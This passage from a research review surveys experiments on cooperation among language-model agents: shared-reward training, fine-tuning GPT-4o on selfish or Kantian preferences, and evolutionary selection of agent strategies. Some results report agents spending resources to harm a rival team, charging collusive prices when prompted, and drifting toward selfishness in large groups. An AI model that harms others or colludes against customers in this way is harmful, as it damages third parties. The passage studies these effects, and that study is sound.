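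A larger experiment with shared reward gives a mixed picture. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a 120-billion-weight model to work in organisations of up to nine copies. The copies divided up tasks and exchanged messages, and the training program gave all of them the same credit for the organisation's result. The researchers then tested the model at different stages of training in games that it had not trained on:

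- **Public goods.** Contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, fell to 31% and ended at about half. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.
- **Stag hunt.** The share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%.
- **Rival teams.** The share of resources that agents spent on harming the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, and later rose to between 10% and 12%.

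In the stag hunt, agents increasingly justified hunting hare by its guaranteed payoff, but they didn't mention self-interest more often. They seem to have become more cautious about relying on others, rather than greedier. During training, one copy of the model couldn't gain at another's expense, so the model may have learned little about partners with different interests. These measurements all come from a single training run, so it is hard to tell lasting effects from fluctuations within that run.

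### Teaching a model Kantian preferences

Fine-tuning on example choices, without rewards, can also change a model's preferences. Lu and colleagues worked out how two agents should play simple economic games: a selfish agent and a Kantian one, *Homo moralis*, which gives some weight to what would happen if its partner acted the same way. They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on the selfish choices and another on the Kantian choices, together with the reasoning behind them. The games included the prisoner's dilemma; a trust game, in which one player can invest money with another who may keep it; and an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split that the other can reject.

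The original GPT-4o cooperated, but Lu and colleagues estimated its Kantian weight (κ) at only 0.05, compared with 0.10 for people. A strong dislike of earning more than its partner fitted its cooperation much better than Kantian preferences did. After fine-tuning, each copy's play matched its assigned preference more closely.

The two copies also gave different answers outside these games. When asked about self-driving cars that might have to sacrifice their passengers, both preferred cars that save the most lives. The selfish copy was less willing to buy such a car when the scenario put family members in it, while the Kantian copy's answer didn't depend on who was inside.

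In a third test, two firms repeatedly set prices. When the prompt emphasised competition, the selfish copy charged the Nash equilibrium price, the Kantian copy charged considerably less, and the original GPT-4o charged slightly more. When the prompt encouraged collusion, all three charged more than the equilibrium price, and the Kantian copy charged the least.

The low prices are surprising because the *Homo moralis* formula predicts that a Kantian agent will charge more than a selfish one, since both firms would earn more if both raised their prices slightly above the equilibrium. Perhaps the fine-tuned model's prices also reflected the interests of customers, which the two-firm formula leaves out. The model seems to have learned a broader idea of moral behaviour than the preference used to generate its training data. The experiment shows that a designer can change a model's preferences,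 but it does not show that those preferences would survive selection.

### Selecting strategies over generations

Researchers can also select among language-model agents without changing any weights, by copying the prompts or strategies of those that earn the most. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests this with groups of 12 agents in a game where a recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. No pair met twice, but donors could see what a recipient had recently given to someone else. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continued for ten generations.

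Of the three models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and GPT-4o became less generous. Claude failed to become more cooperative in two of its five runs. Agents in those two runs gave away 44% and 47% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. Small differences at the start may therefore decide the outcome, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

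Selection may not have caused these changes, because the model also rewrites the strategies it passes on. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that this bias caused the results.

One can measure such a bias by running the same process without selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did so in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that solved arithmetic problems. In one version, wrong answers could bankrupt an agent, and a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt then replaced its own. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When the researchers removed and copied agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the second rise could be due to chance, but rewriting alone might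 account for half of the apparent effect of selection. When agents instead paid for every token (roughly, every piece of a word) they wrote, accuracy fell to 10%. Selection must have caused that fall, since rewriting alone did not lower accuracy.

Willis and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, avoided rewriting between generations. They asked models for complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some aggressive, some cooperative and some neutral, and then let selection change only how common each attitude was. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated this with four newer models and three ways of asking for strategies. Each simulation had 12 agents and ended when one attitude had taken over. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude won, with the range across the 12 combinations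 of model and prompt:

| Aggressive agents at the start | Mistakes | Aggressive wins if selection has no effect | Actual aggressive wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 33% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% of moves | 33% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | None | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% of moves | 67% | 52–77% |

Selection worked against aggression in every combination when there were no mistakes, but with mistakes the results were much closer to what chance alone would produce. The high figures in the last row are therefore mostly due to the aggressive majority at the start.

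Cooperative strategies did well because they were reciprocal. Those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in response to the standard prompt cooperated in 99% of rounds with each other, but in only 30% against aggressive strategies. They earned more than aggressive strategies against every type of partner. Claude had already written reciprocity into the strategies, and selection only made it more common. When Claude first criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones became much more competitive. If 8 of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start and there were no mistakes, aggressive strategies won 59% of the time, compared with 12% without the rewriting step.

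Larger groups can produce the opposite result. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents based on three recent models imitated more successful agents in three social dilemmas. Large groups became mostly selfish in all three games, but in groups of four, selection between groups preserved some cooperation in two. The difference from Zúñiga Bolívar's results may come from the games as well as the group sizes. In a pair, an agent can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else, but an agent that stops contributing to a common pool also hurts everyone who still cooperates.
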